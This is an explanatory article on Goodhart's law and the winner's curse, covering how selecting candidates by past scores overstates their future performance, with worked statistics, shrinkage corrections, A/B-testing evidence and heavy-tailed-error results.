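# Goodhart's law when systems are selected by past performance

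## What does it mean to select a system by its past record?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy, and writers on education, policing and machine learning have since taken it up. People use past results as such a measure when they choose among competing systems, because they want good future results. For example, an investor picks the fund with the best returns over the last five years, an agency hires the forecasters who did best in a trial, and an engineer keeps whichever version of a program passes the most tests.

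Suppose that 1,000 people with no skill at predicting coin flips each guess the results of ten flips, and an employer hires whoever guesses best. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance of at least one perfect score is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. At least one score of nine or better is almost certain. The employer will therefore almost certainly hire someone who guessed nine or ten flips correctly, but that person will get only five right on average in the next ten.

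The winner did call all ten flips correctly, nobody lied, and the coins did not change. Ten correct guesses would have been remarkable from the only applicant, but chance alone would produce roughly that score for the best of 1,000. A reader who sees only the winner's score cannot tell how many people took the test.

A *candidate* is any system someone may choose, such as a forecaster, trading rule, model or program. Its *record* is its measured score on past cases, which the chooser uses to pick it. The *target* is what the chooser wants, here the candidate's performance on future cases. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a target, such as a record. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the chooser selects on the record, and it rises with the number of candidates compared and falls with the number kept. For example, pressure is strong when the chooser hires only one guesser in 1,000 and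 weak when the chooser rejects only the worst ten. *Held-out cases*, such as the second ten flips, are those that played no part in building or choosing the candidate.

People use records to rank candidates, to estimate how good the winner is, and to guide further search. A record that is good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another. For ranking, only the order matters. Ranking the coin guessers doesn't help the employer choose, but it does no harm either, since any other applicant would have done equally well. If candidates differ in skill and luck is the only source of error in their records, the top scorer is still the best bet, as Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

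A past record is less reliable for estimating future performance than for choosing whom to hire. An employer who expects ten correct guesses from the new hire will overestimate by a factor of two. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose by one proxy and estimate with a second whose errors are independent of the first's, as engineers do when they set some data aside for testing. This works only if the second set of cases isn't also used to choose. If the employer has the top fifty guessers call the next ten flips and hires the best of them, the new flips become part of the record used to choose.

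Steering uses the record to choose where a search goes next. A program that evolves other programs keeps the high scorers, makes variants of them and scores the variants in turn. If a program scores well by luck, its score overstates how good it is, and the search builds the next round of variants from that program.

### Two scores

Much of the evidence on selection comes from forecasting and finance, and each field has a standard way of scoring a candidate.

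Forecasters who give probabilities usually receive a Brier score. It goes back to weather forecasting, where, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked, people had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

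Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. Take two forecasts from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*: 0.92 for one event and 0.34 for another. If the first event happens and the second does not, the squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and the score is 0.061. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version adds up the errors over every possible outcome, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question; some tournaments still use it.)

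The score squares the error so that forecasters who want a low average score do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, and who states f, expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Luck still affects the score. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

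In finance the usual yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed to compare investments that carry different amounts of risk. The formula in MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* is

S = (r − r_f)/σ

where r is the return on the portfolio, r_f is the return on a risk-free asset such as a short-term government bill, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how much they vary. For a past record, r is the average return over the period. A fund that averages 9% a year while bills pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A second fund that averages 15% with a standard deviation of 30% has a ratio of 0.4, so it earned more and ranks lower.

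A short record leaves this ratio very uncertain. If yearly returns are independent, luck shifts their average over T years by about σ/√T, and the ratio by about 1/√T. Over four years, the ratio shifts by about 0.5, which is as large as the first fund's ratio.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1968 Goodhart joined the Bank of England, where economists were arguing over whether the demand for money, meaning how much of it people and firms would hold, could be predicted from incomes, prices and interest rates. He estimated the relationship for Britain and found it fairly stable. If it was stable, the Bank could manage the money supply through interest rates alone, and it used his work as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equation then broke down within a couple of years.

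Hacche's 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, measured the failure. It fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrower measure, only two errors were that large. Hacche considered faults in the equations but thought a change in the banking system was the more likely cause. The 1971 reform had led banks to compete for large deposits by offering better interest rates, which gave people a new reason to hold money.

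M3 was also the measure that the Bank had preferred. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he turned this into a joke law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory. In the 1997 memoir he dropped "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse".

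According to the same entry, each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income until then. Because the central banks were choosing by past record, some disappointment was to be expected from luck alone. The measure that looks steadiest over a given decade has probably been lucky in that decade. But the end of that luck can only bring the chosen measure back towards the others' level of stability. If the chosen measures really ended up less predictable than the rejected ones, something else was at work, and Hacche's account of the banks is a good candidate for Britain.

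Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, reads the law as being about regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of the time. He distinguishes it from the warning that a correlation may be spurious, and luck was not Goodhart's subject. For example, sales of wedding rings may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

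The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a related idea, with early versions dating from 1969. His best-known statement of it, in a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), offered two "pessimistic laws" about social statistics. The more an indicator is used in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrate both. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that officers left complaints off the books until they had solved them, which corrupted the statistic. The use of clearance rates also distorted justice. Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that Skolnick believed the burglar had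 not committed.

Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to some of its questions. He also reported rumours that some remedial programmes admitted only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test, to take advantage of regression to the mean. When scores depend partly on luck, extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones, so these pupils' scores would tend to rise even if the teaching had no effect. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

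Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Here "target" has its everyday sense of a goal somebody sets.) It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities, and closely follows a sentence in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Strathern was writing about examinations. As an upper second-class degree becomes the expected result, it becomes less useful for distinguishing between students.

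These three claims differ. Goodhart's is that a relationship between two quantities weakens when a government relies on it for control, whether or not anybody means to deceive. Campbell's is that corruption grows with the stakes, which requires people who stand to gain. It also covers damage to the activity being measured, which Goodhart's leaves out. Strathern's is the broadest and least careful, since read literally it implies that no measure adopted as a goal is a good one. None of the three quite fits the coin guessers, because the employer put no pressure on the coins and the guessers had no way to corrupt the test.

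### Four mechanisms

Garrabrant's essay split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. Other writers divide the law differently, but the four names are widely used.

*Regressional* failure happens because a record reflects both lasting quality and luck, so choosing the highest record selects for both. The hired coin guesser is the extreme case, because the guesser's score is entirely luck.

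*Extremal* failure occurs when the record predicts the target among ordinary candidates but not among those with extreme records. For example, a higher return may be a fair sign of good management across most funds, but the fund with the highest return of the year may have borrowed heavily and bet everything on one share.

In *causal* failure, the chooser acts to raise the record in a way that does not improve the target. An agency that drills its forecasters on the questions from an old trial will raise their scores on that trial without improving their judgement of new questions.

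*Adversarial* failure requires a second party who knows how the chooser will use the record and arranges for a high record to serve goals other than the chooser's. For example, a fund company can start twenty small funds in private, close the losers, and offer the public the one with the best record.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the chooser as someone who sees only a metric M, not the goal G, and accepts any candidate whose M is at or above a threshold c. Raising c increases the selection pressure. In the simplest regressional case, M equals G plus random noise, so candidates above a high threshold tend to have both a high G and noise that raises their M. Regressional and extremal failure can arise from this selection alone. Causal failure requires the chooser to intervene in the system, and only adversarial failure requires other agents with their own aims.

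So a past record can mislead even when nobody cheats, and when we simply choose among existing systems, most of the danger is of this kind. Garrabrant's example is choosing among algorithms by their scores on test inputs. The choice does not change how any algorithm performs, so causal failure cannot occur. It can occur when an engineer goes beyond choosing and rewrites an algorithm until it passes the tests.

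Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's law, but the original British case doesn't clearly fit it. Goodhart's own later work fits it better. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction models that learn from clean data and are then applied to people who alter their own details, at some cost, to get a better prediction. Hacche's account of the early 1970s describes no such manipulation. The banks wanted deposits and had no evident interest in misleading the Bank of England about M3, yet the equation still failed.

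## Why does the winner's past score overstate its future performance?

A simple model accounts for the overstatement. Suppose that each candidate has a lasting level of skill S, and that its record R is this skill plus luck L:

R = S + L

Skill is whatever carries over to new cases. Luck is whatever does not, such as which questions happened to come up in a forecasting trial. It averages zero and has nothing to do with skill. Let μ be the average skill in the group, and let σ_S and σ_L be the standard deviations of skill and luck across candidates. Since skill and luck are independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) add up, and the records have a variance of σ_S² + σ_L². *Reliability* is the share of this variance that comes from skill:

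reliability = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_L²)

The coin guessers' records have a reliability of 0 because the guessers do not differ in skill. A test whose scores involved no luck would have a reliability of 1.

The chooser sees R and wants to know S. The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of skill and record is σ_S², since luck is unrelated to skill, and the variance of the record is σ_S² + σ_L². The slope is therefore the reliability:

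best estimate of S = μ + reliability × (R − μ)

If skill and luck both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), no other estimate has a smaller average squared error than this one. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls every record towards the group's average.

Suppose a group of forecasters averages 60 points on a test with a reliability of 0.4. A forecaster who scores 90 has an estimated skill of 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 72. That is also the best guess for the forecaster's score on a second test, because luck on the new questions averages zero. Someone who scored 30 should rise to about 48. Both shifts toward the average are examples of regression to the mean. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

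An organisation can measure reliability by giving every forecaster two tests of equal length with different questions. Each forecaster's two scores then contain the same skill but separate luck, so the correlation between the first scores and the second equals the reliability. Longer tests are more reliable because averaging over n questions divides the variance of luck by n.

### The best of many candidates

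The winner's past score is further above the average than any other candidate's, so it has the largest expected drop back toward the average. The size of that drop depends on how many candidates there were.

Suppose each of 100 candidates has a record equal to skill plus luck, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The records have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top record averages √2 × 2.51, or 3.55. The reliability is one half, so the skill behind that record averages only 1.77. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate disappears on new cases. The *overstatement*, meaning the gain measured on the cases used for selection minus the gain on held-out cases, is also 1.77. Selecting by record still raises average skill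 by 1.77 compared with picking at random, which would give an average of 0.

The figure of 2.51 comes from a formula for the expected highest of N independent standard normal draws:

m(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the density of the normal distribution at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. Any of the N draws may turn out highest, and a draw at z is the highest if the other N − 1 all fall below it. A computer can evaluate the integral easily. For quick work there is an approximation by the statistician Gunnar Blom:

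m(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile back into a score. For N = 100 it puts the winner at about the 99.4th percentile.

The average of the highest draw, m(N), also has a simple upper bound, √(2 ln N). If M is the highest draw and t is any positive number, then e^(tM) is one of the N quantities e^(tZ), one for each draw Z, so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of them averages e^(t²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most N × e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t × m(N)) is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms gives m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). This derivation doesn't require the draws to be independent, so the bound also holds for candidates whose records are correlated.

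The last two columns of this table apply the formula to the worked example, with skill and luck each having a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates (N) | Expected highest draw, m(N) | Blom's approximation | Bound, √(2 ln N) | Winner's average record | Winner's average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
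| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

People often treat the bound as the expected value, but it is much too high for small groups. It does show how slowly the maximum grows. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68 to the winner's skill, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.52. The overstatement grows by the same amounts because luck makes up half of the winner's lead in this example.

In general the winner's record leads the average by m(N) × √(σ_S² + σ_L²), and the share of that lead due to luck is 1 minus the reliability. Multiplying the two gives

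overstatement = m(N) × σ_L² / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

More noise increases the overstatement and makes the winner less skilled on average, so an impressive top score may be a sign of a poor test. If the 100 candidates and their skill stay the same but the standard deviation of luck doubles to 2, the average winning record rises from 3.55 to 5.61, while the winner's average skill falls from 1.77 to 1.12. If the chooser instead lengthens the test until the standard deviation of luck is 0.5, the average winning record drops to 2.80 and the winner's average skill rises to 2.24.

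When candidates do not differ in skill, the overstatement is m(N) × σ_L. For 1,000 people each guessing ten coin flips, σ_L is 1.58 and m(N) is 3.24, so the formula gives an average winning score of 5 + 1.58 × 3.24, or 10.1. This exceeds the maximum possible score of 10 because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and coin-flip scores are only roughly normal. The true average is about 9.6.

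### Unbiased estimates and disappointed choosers

The result holds even without a normal distribution or anything like skill. *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (J. Richard Harrison and James March, 1984) describes the general problem. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, that is, each is right on average. Wishful thinking may make the disappointment worse.

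Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its other common name and worked out a remedy. The basic proof compares W, the project the manager chooses because it has the highest estimate, with B, the project that is truly best. W and B may be the same project. W's estimate is always at least as high as B's, and B's estimate averages B's true value because the estimates are unbiased. So W's estimate averages at least B's true value, which is at least as high as W's true value. On average, then, the chosen project's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher whenever errors sometimes change which project has the highest estimate.

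Economists call a closely related effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia article on Arbital, gives an example in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. Every bid is right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high. If ten people bid and their errors have a standard deviation of $2, the table above implies an average winning bid of about $13. Writers now use "winner's curse" both for auctions, where many people estimate the value of one item, and for cases like Smith and Winkler's, where one manager estimates the values of many items.

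In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, a manager chooses among three projects, all truly worth 0, using independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the manager should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are spaced 1 apart, 0.21 when they are 2 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. These three figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation mistake led the original article to understate the results, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of 1. As the gaps widen, the best project wins more often on its merits, and the manager picks it 73% of the time at a spacing of 1 and 98% at a spacing of 3.

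Their remedy is to shrink the estimates before choosing. This requires a *prior*, a description of how true values are distributed, made before seeing the estimates. In the skill-plus-luck model, the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_S, and combining it with a record by Bayes' rule gives the shrinkage formula above. The shrunken estimate equals the average skill of all candidates with that record, and winning adds no information once the record is known. In the worked example, candidates with a record of 3.55 have an average skill of 1.77 whether or not another candidate did better, so a chooser who expects 1.77 will be right on average.

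This works only if the prior is right. Suppose the chooser in the example believes that skill has a standard deviation of 2, when it is actually 1. The chooser will shrink the top record by only a fifth, expect 2.84, and be disappointed by about 1.06. If the chooser believes the standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate will be 0.71 and the winner will beat it by about 1.06. Arbital raises a harder objection, that a search over a very large set of options will tend to find the ones the prior gets most wrong. This is true, but it matters less in a choice among a hundred similar candidates, because their records show roughly how much they differ. The chooser can subtract the variance due to luck from the variance of the records to estimate σ_S².

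### Errors that every candidate shares

So far we have assumed that each candidate's luck is separate. In practice, candidates often take the same test, and some of the luck affects them all. If a forecasting trial happens to fall in an uneventful year, everyone who predicts little change scores better.

Shared luck moves all the records up or down together, so only luck that differs between candidates can change who wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, include this distinction in a model of programs that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the best-scoring revisions. Every revision is compared with the version currently in use on the same test questions. If that version had bad luck on those questions, all the revisions look better than they are.

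To account for shared luck, the chooser should leave it out of σ_L and measure each record from the group's average on that test. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose that half of the variance of luck is shared. The luck that differs between candidates then has a variance of 0.5, and the reliability of the comparison rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The winner leads the group's average by 3.07, of which 2.05 is skill and 1.02 is luck. So the overstatement falls from 1.77 to 1.02, and the chooser gets a better candidate. If all the luck were shared, the most skilled candidate would always win and the expected overstatement would be zero.

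The winner's absolute score includes shared luck, which has a standard deviation of 0.71 in this example however many candidates the chooser compares. A chooser may therefore correctly conclude that one forecaster is much better than the rest and still be badly wrong about how well that forecaster will do next year. Over many tests these errors cancel out, provided the chooser always picks somebody.

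Errors shared by all candidates do not cancel if the chooser acts only when the winner's score passes some threshold, because good shared luck then makes acting more likely. Even a single candidate then has a winner's curse. Hu and Tang give the example of a change whose true effect is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error. An engineer who accepts the change only when it appears to help will usually reject it, but when the engineer does accept it, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

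### Choosing well despite the overstatement

Shrinkage with a single reliability multiplies every candidate's distance from the average by the same positive number. It therefore leaves their order unchanged, and the top scorer is still the best bet. (This assumes that all the records are equally reliable. A candidate with a very short record can top the list without having the highest estimated skill.)

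In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the error in the winner's estimated value from *regret*, the amount lost by not choosing the best option. Regret depends only on which option the chooser picks, so correcting the winner's estimate afterwards doesn't change it. The most skilled of the 100 candidates has an average skill of 2.51, so a chooser whose pick averages 1.77 has an average regret of about 0.7. In simulated experiments with two or more treatments, Berman and colleagues found no single correction method that was best for every purpose. To keep regret low, they recommend choosing the treatment with the highest raw average.

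Smith and Winkler's three projects show how different disappointment and regret can be. Expected disappointment is greatest when all three projects have the same true value, but regret is then zero because every choice is equally good. As the projects' true values diverge, choosing the wrong one leads to regret, while expected disappointment shrinks.

The overstatement does harm when someone uses the winner's score to make another decision. Suppose that replacing an average system with the winner is worthwhile only if the winner is more than 2.5 points better in skill. A winning record of 3.55 makes the change look worthwhile, but the expected gain is only 1.77. Berman and colleagues describe companies that face this kind of decision when they judge whether a new version beats a well-tested old one by enough to justify switching. The same problem arises when a company sets budgets based on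 what past winners seem to have achieved.

### The winner's curse in online experiments

Internet companies have measured the effect on a large scale because they run thousands of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of a control group. It usually launches the feature if the measured gain is statistically significant. To see what a team achieved in a year, managers may add up the measured gains from all its launches.

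*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studies the error in such totals. Each measured gain is unbiased before the company decides what to launch, but the launched features are disproportionately those whose measurements were too high. Suppose the company launches a feature when its measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the measurement error. A feature with no effect rarely passes, but when it does, its measured gain averages 2.34 standard errors. A feature with a true gain of 2 standard errors passes about half the time, and its measured gain then averages 2.77. A feature with a true gain of 4 standard errors nearly always passes, and its measured gain then overstates the true gain by only about 1% on average.

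Lee and Shen's correction estimates how much upward error the launch rule adds to the total and subtracts it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that this corrects the total for a group of features, not the estimate for any one of them. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the bias would remain even with infinitely many experiments if each had a limited number of users. Extra experiments of the same size add lucky winners at the same rate as they add good features.

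Deng and colleagues also demonstrated the bias in real data. They randomly split the users in each of 1,026 experiments by one product team into two halves, then selected the 168 experiments whose effect on a measure of user engagement was significant at the 10% level in the first half. About 103 would have passed by chance if none of the 1,026 features had any effect. The second halves played no part in the selection, so their measurements were unbiased. The effects in the second halves were generally closer to zero than those in the first, and the gap was wider in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. The largest effects needed little correction, which suggests that a few features really had unusually large effects.

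A stricter check is to run the experiment again. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of predicting the second result in 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. Compared with using the original measurements unchanged, shrinking every estimate towards zero by a rule based on a single prior reduced the average error by 12%, and a more flexible method that shrinks large effects less reduced it by 21%. The simple rule had shrunk the winners too much. Even a perfect estimate of each feature's effect would have left some error, because the repeat measurements are also affected by luck.

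In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler used shrinkage to estimate the total effect of the features that met a standard launch rule in Amazon's A/B tests in 2023. The estimated effect on a measure of customer engagement was 41% of the sum of the measured gains. This figure comes from a model, not from repeated tests, and it depends on the prior. In Kessler's simulations, though, shrinkage did worse than the raw sum only when the true variance of the effects was more than four times what the company assumed in its prior.

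The correction also changed how the twelve product groups compared. It cut one group's share of the total effect by about half and raised another's by around 40%, moving the latter from sixth place to third. Kessler's formula shrinks imprecise measurements more than precise ones, so it reduces the groups' totals by different proportions.

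## When is the top scorer the wrong choice?

Shrinkage can also change the order of candidates when some records are noisier than others, so that the top scorer no longer has the highest expected skill. Suppose skill in a group averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate scores 4 on a short test, where luck has a standard deviation of 2. That record has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the candidate's expected skill is 0.8. Another candidate scores 2 on a long test, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. That record has a reliability of 0.8, so the second candidate's expected skill is 1.6 and they are probably better than the first.

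With more candidates, the noisiest records make up nearly all the top scores. If fifty candidates take the short test and fifty take the long one, the best record averages 5.03 on the short test and 2.51 on the long one, but the expected skill behind those records is 1.01 and 2.01, respectively. A chooser who goes by raw scores will almost always pick someone who took the short test, and will get about half the skill expected from the top scorer on the long test. The chooser can correct for this by shrinking each record according to its reliability before ranking, but this requires knowing how noisy each record is.

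### Extreme results as a sign of unreliability

When the chooser doesn't know whose luck varies more, the record gives a clue. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the candidates and 4 for the other half. A candidate with a record of 2 has a 46% chance of belonging to the steadier half and an expected skill of 0.79. At a record of 4, that chance is only 1%, and the expected skill drops to 0.26. If luck had the same spread for everyone, the candidate with the higher record would be the better choice.

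*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) argues that the top scorer can be the wrong choice when earlier success makes later success more likely. One of the paper's models is a fifty-round game with this property. As an illustration, suppose one player has a 90% chance of winning each round, regardless of earlier results. A rival has a 50% chance in the first round, then a 95% chance after every win and a 5% chance after every loss, and so wins half of all rounds in the long run. The better player wins all fifty rounds about 0.5% of the time, and the rival does so about 4% of the time. If both types are equally common, a perfect run is about eight times as likely to come from the weaker player.

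Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

Suppose two forecasters see the same signal, which equals the outcome plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster halves the signal, following the shrinkage formula, and the overreactor reports it unchanged. When the outcome is more than 2 standard deviations above average, the overreactor's forecast also exceeds that threshold in 64% of cases, and the careful forecaster's in 6%. But the overreactor's average squared error is twice as large. Only 18% of the overreactor's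 forecasts above the threshold are followed by an outcome above it, compared with 61% of the careful forecaster's.

*That guy who called the big one? Don't listen to him* describes Denrell and Fang's study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of about fifty economists. They took forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success on those outcomes with their overall accuracy. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reported that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst accuracy of all. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

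The 41.5% is one person's record over three years, so it proves little on its own. The wider pattern, that the economists closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate overall, is more persuasive. Denrell mentions Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period by predicting high inflation after he visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

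Judging forecasters only on the years with a crash gives full marks to someone who predicts a crash every year. The remedy is to score every forecast, including those for years without a crash.

### Luck with a long tail

Choosing the top scorer can go wrong even when every candidate's luck follows the same distribution. The risk depends on the distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly the chance of a value above x falls as x grows. The normal distribution has a light tail, so fewer than 1% of values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. In a power law, which has a heavy tail, each doubling of x divides the chance by the same number, so enormous values are rare but not extremely rare.

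Suppose half the candidates have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. The table shows how many candidates with records above a threshold are skilled, first if luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and then if it follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

| Record above | Skilled, normal luck | Skilled, Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
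| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

To score above 10, a skilled candidate needs luck above 9 and an unskilled one needs luck above 10. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, these two events are almost equally likely, so a score above 10 hardly distinguishes skilled candidates from unskilled ones.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of fifty firms, each with the same skill and luck throughout its life. In every period, new firms, half of them skilled, replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the share rose, then fell back to nearly half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, so they were worse choices to imitate.

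For a single group of candidates without replacements, they proved that survival eventually gives no information about skill if and only if luck is *long-tailed*, meaning that a value known to exceed some very large number c is almost certain to exceed c + 1 too. The log-normal distribution is long-tailed, even though its tail is lighter than the Cauchy's.

The decline also requires luck that lasts. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every period, the skilled share rose steadily under both distributions, and they proved that this holds for any continuous distribution. A survivor then has to pass many separate tests, and the early ones still provide some information about skill because their thresholds are moderate. So it matters whether a candidate's record comes from many independent trials or from one early lucky break with lasting effects.

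### When harder selection stops helping

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results about a chooser who accepts only records above a threshold t. As before, the record is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent.

Suppose luck, L, has such a light tail that P(L > t + 1)/P(L > t) goes to 0 as t grows, as it does when luck is normally distributed. If skill has a finite average and no upper limit, the average skill of accepted candidates then rises without limit as the chooser raises the threshold t.

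The average skill of accepted candidates can instead fall back to the average of the whole group, which makes selection no better than picking at random. This happens when luck is *subexponential* and skill has a clearly lighter tail than luck. Subexponential means that, for very large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does, so a huge total almost always comes from one huge draw. The tail condition is that t^p × P(S > t)/P(L > t) goes to 0 for some p above 1.

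The proof starts from the fact that a candidate with skill s gets through if luck exceeds t − s. It divides candidates into four ranges of skill, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t:

- Between −h and h, the tail of luck is so flat that everyone has nearly the same chance of getting through. The mix of skills in this range therefore stays as it was.
- Below −h, candidates are rare and need even more luck than the others.
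- Between h and t − h, a candidate needs both high skill and considerable luck, which is less likely than ordinary skill and one enormous stroke of luck.
- Above t − h, skill alone is almost enough, but its lighter tail makes such candidates too rare to affect the average.

Ordinary candidates therefore make up almost the whole accepted group.

The target often has a maximum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) covers this case among others. Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the record equals the target plus an independent error. The error is always at least 0.05 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)³. Across all candidates, the record has a correlation of 0.99 with the target, so it looks like an excellent guide.

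| Candidates accepted | Average target |
|---|---|
| Top 4% | 0.96 |
| Top 0.6% | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 21,000 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 6.8 million | 0.53 |

Accepting about the top 4% works best here, and any stricter cutoff does worse. The chooser could easily miss this, because the past records of accepted candidates keep improving as the cutoff gets stricter.

Within the accepted group, the record and the target can even be negatively correlated. When a power-law error exceeds a large value y, the average excess is proportional to y (y/2 in this example). A candidate with target g needs an error of at least t − g to reach the threshold t, so its record averages t + (t − g)/2 if it is accepted. Worse candidates that get through therefore overshoot the threshold by more on average. A light-tailed error doesn't have this effect. If the error in the example were exponential with an average of 0.1,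 the average target would level off at 0.90.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from their results: with heavy-tailed error, it may be counterproductive to accept a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between record and target. A correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the choice only to about the top half, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is useful as a warning but too crude for setting a threshold. In the example above, it gives a limit of 15%, but the average target keeps improving until the accepted fraction falls to about 4%.

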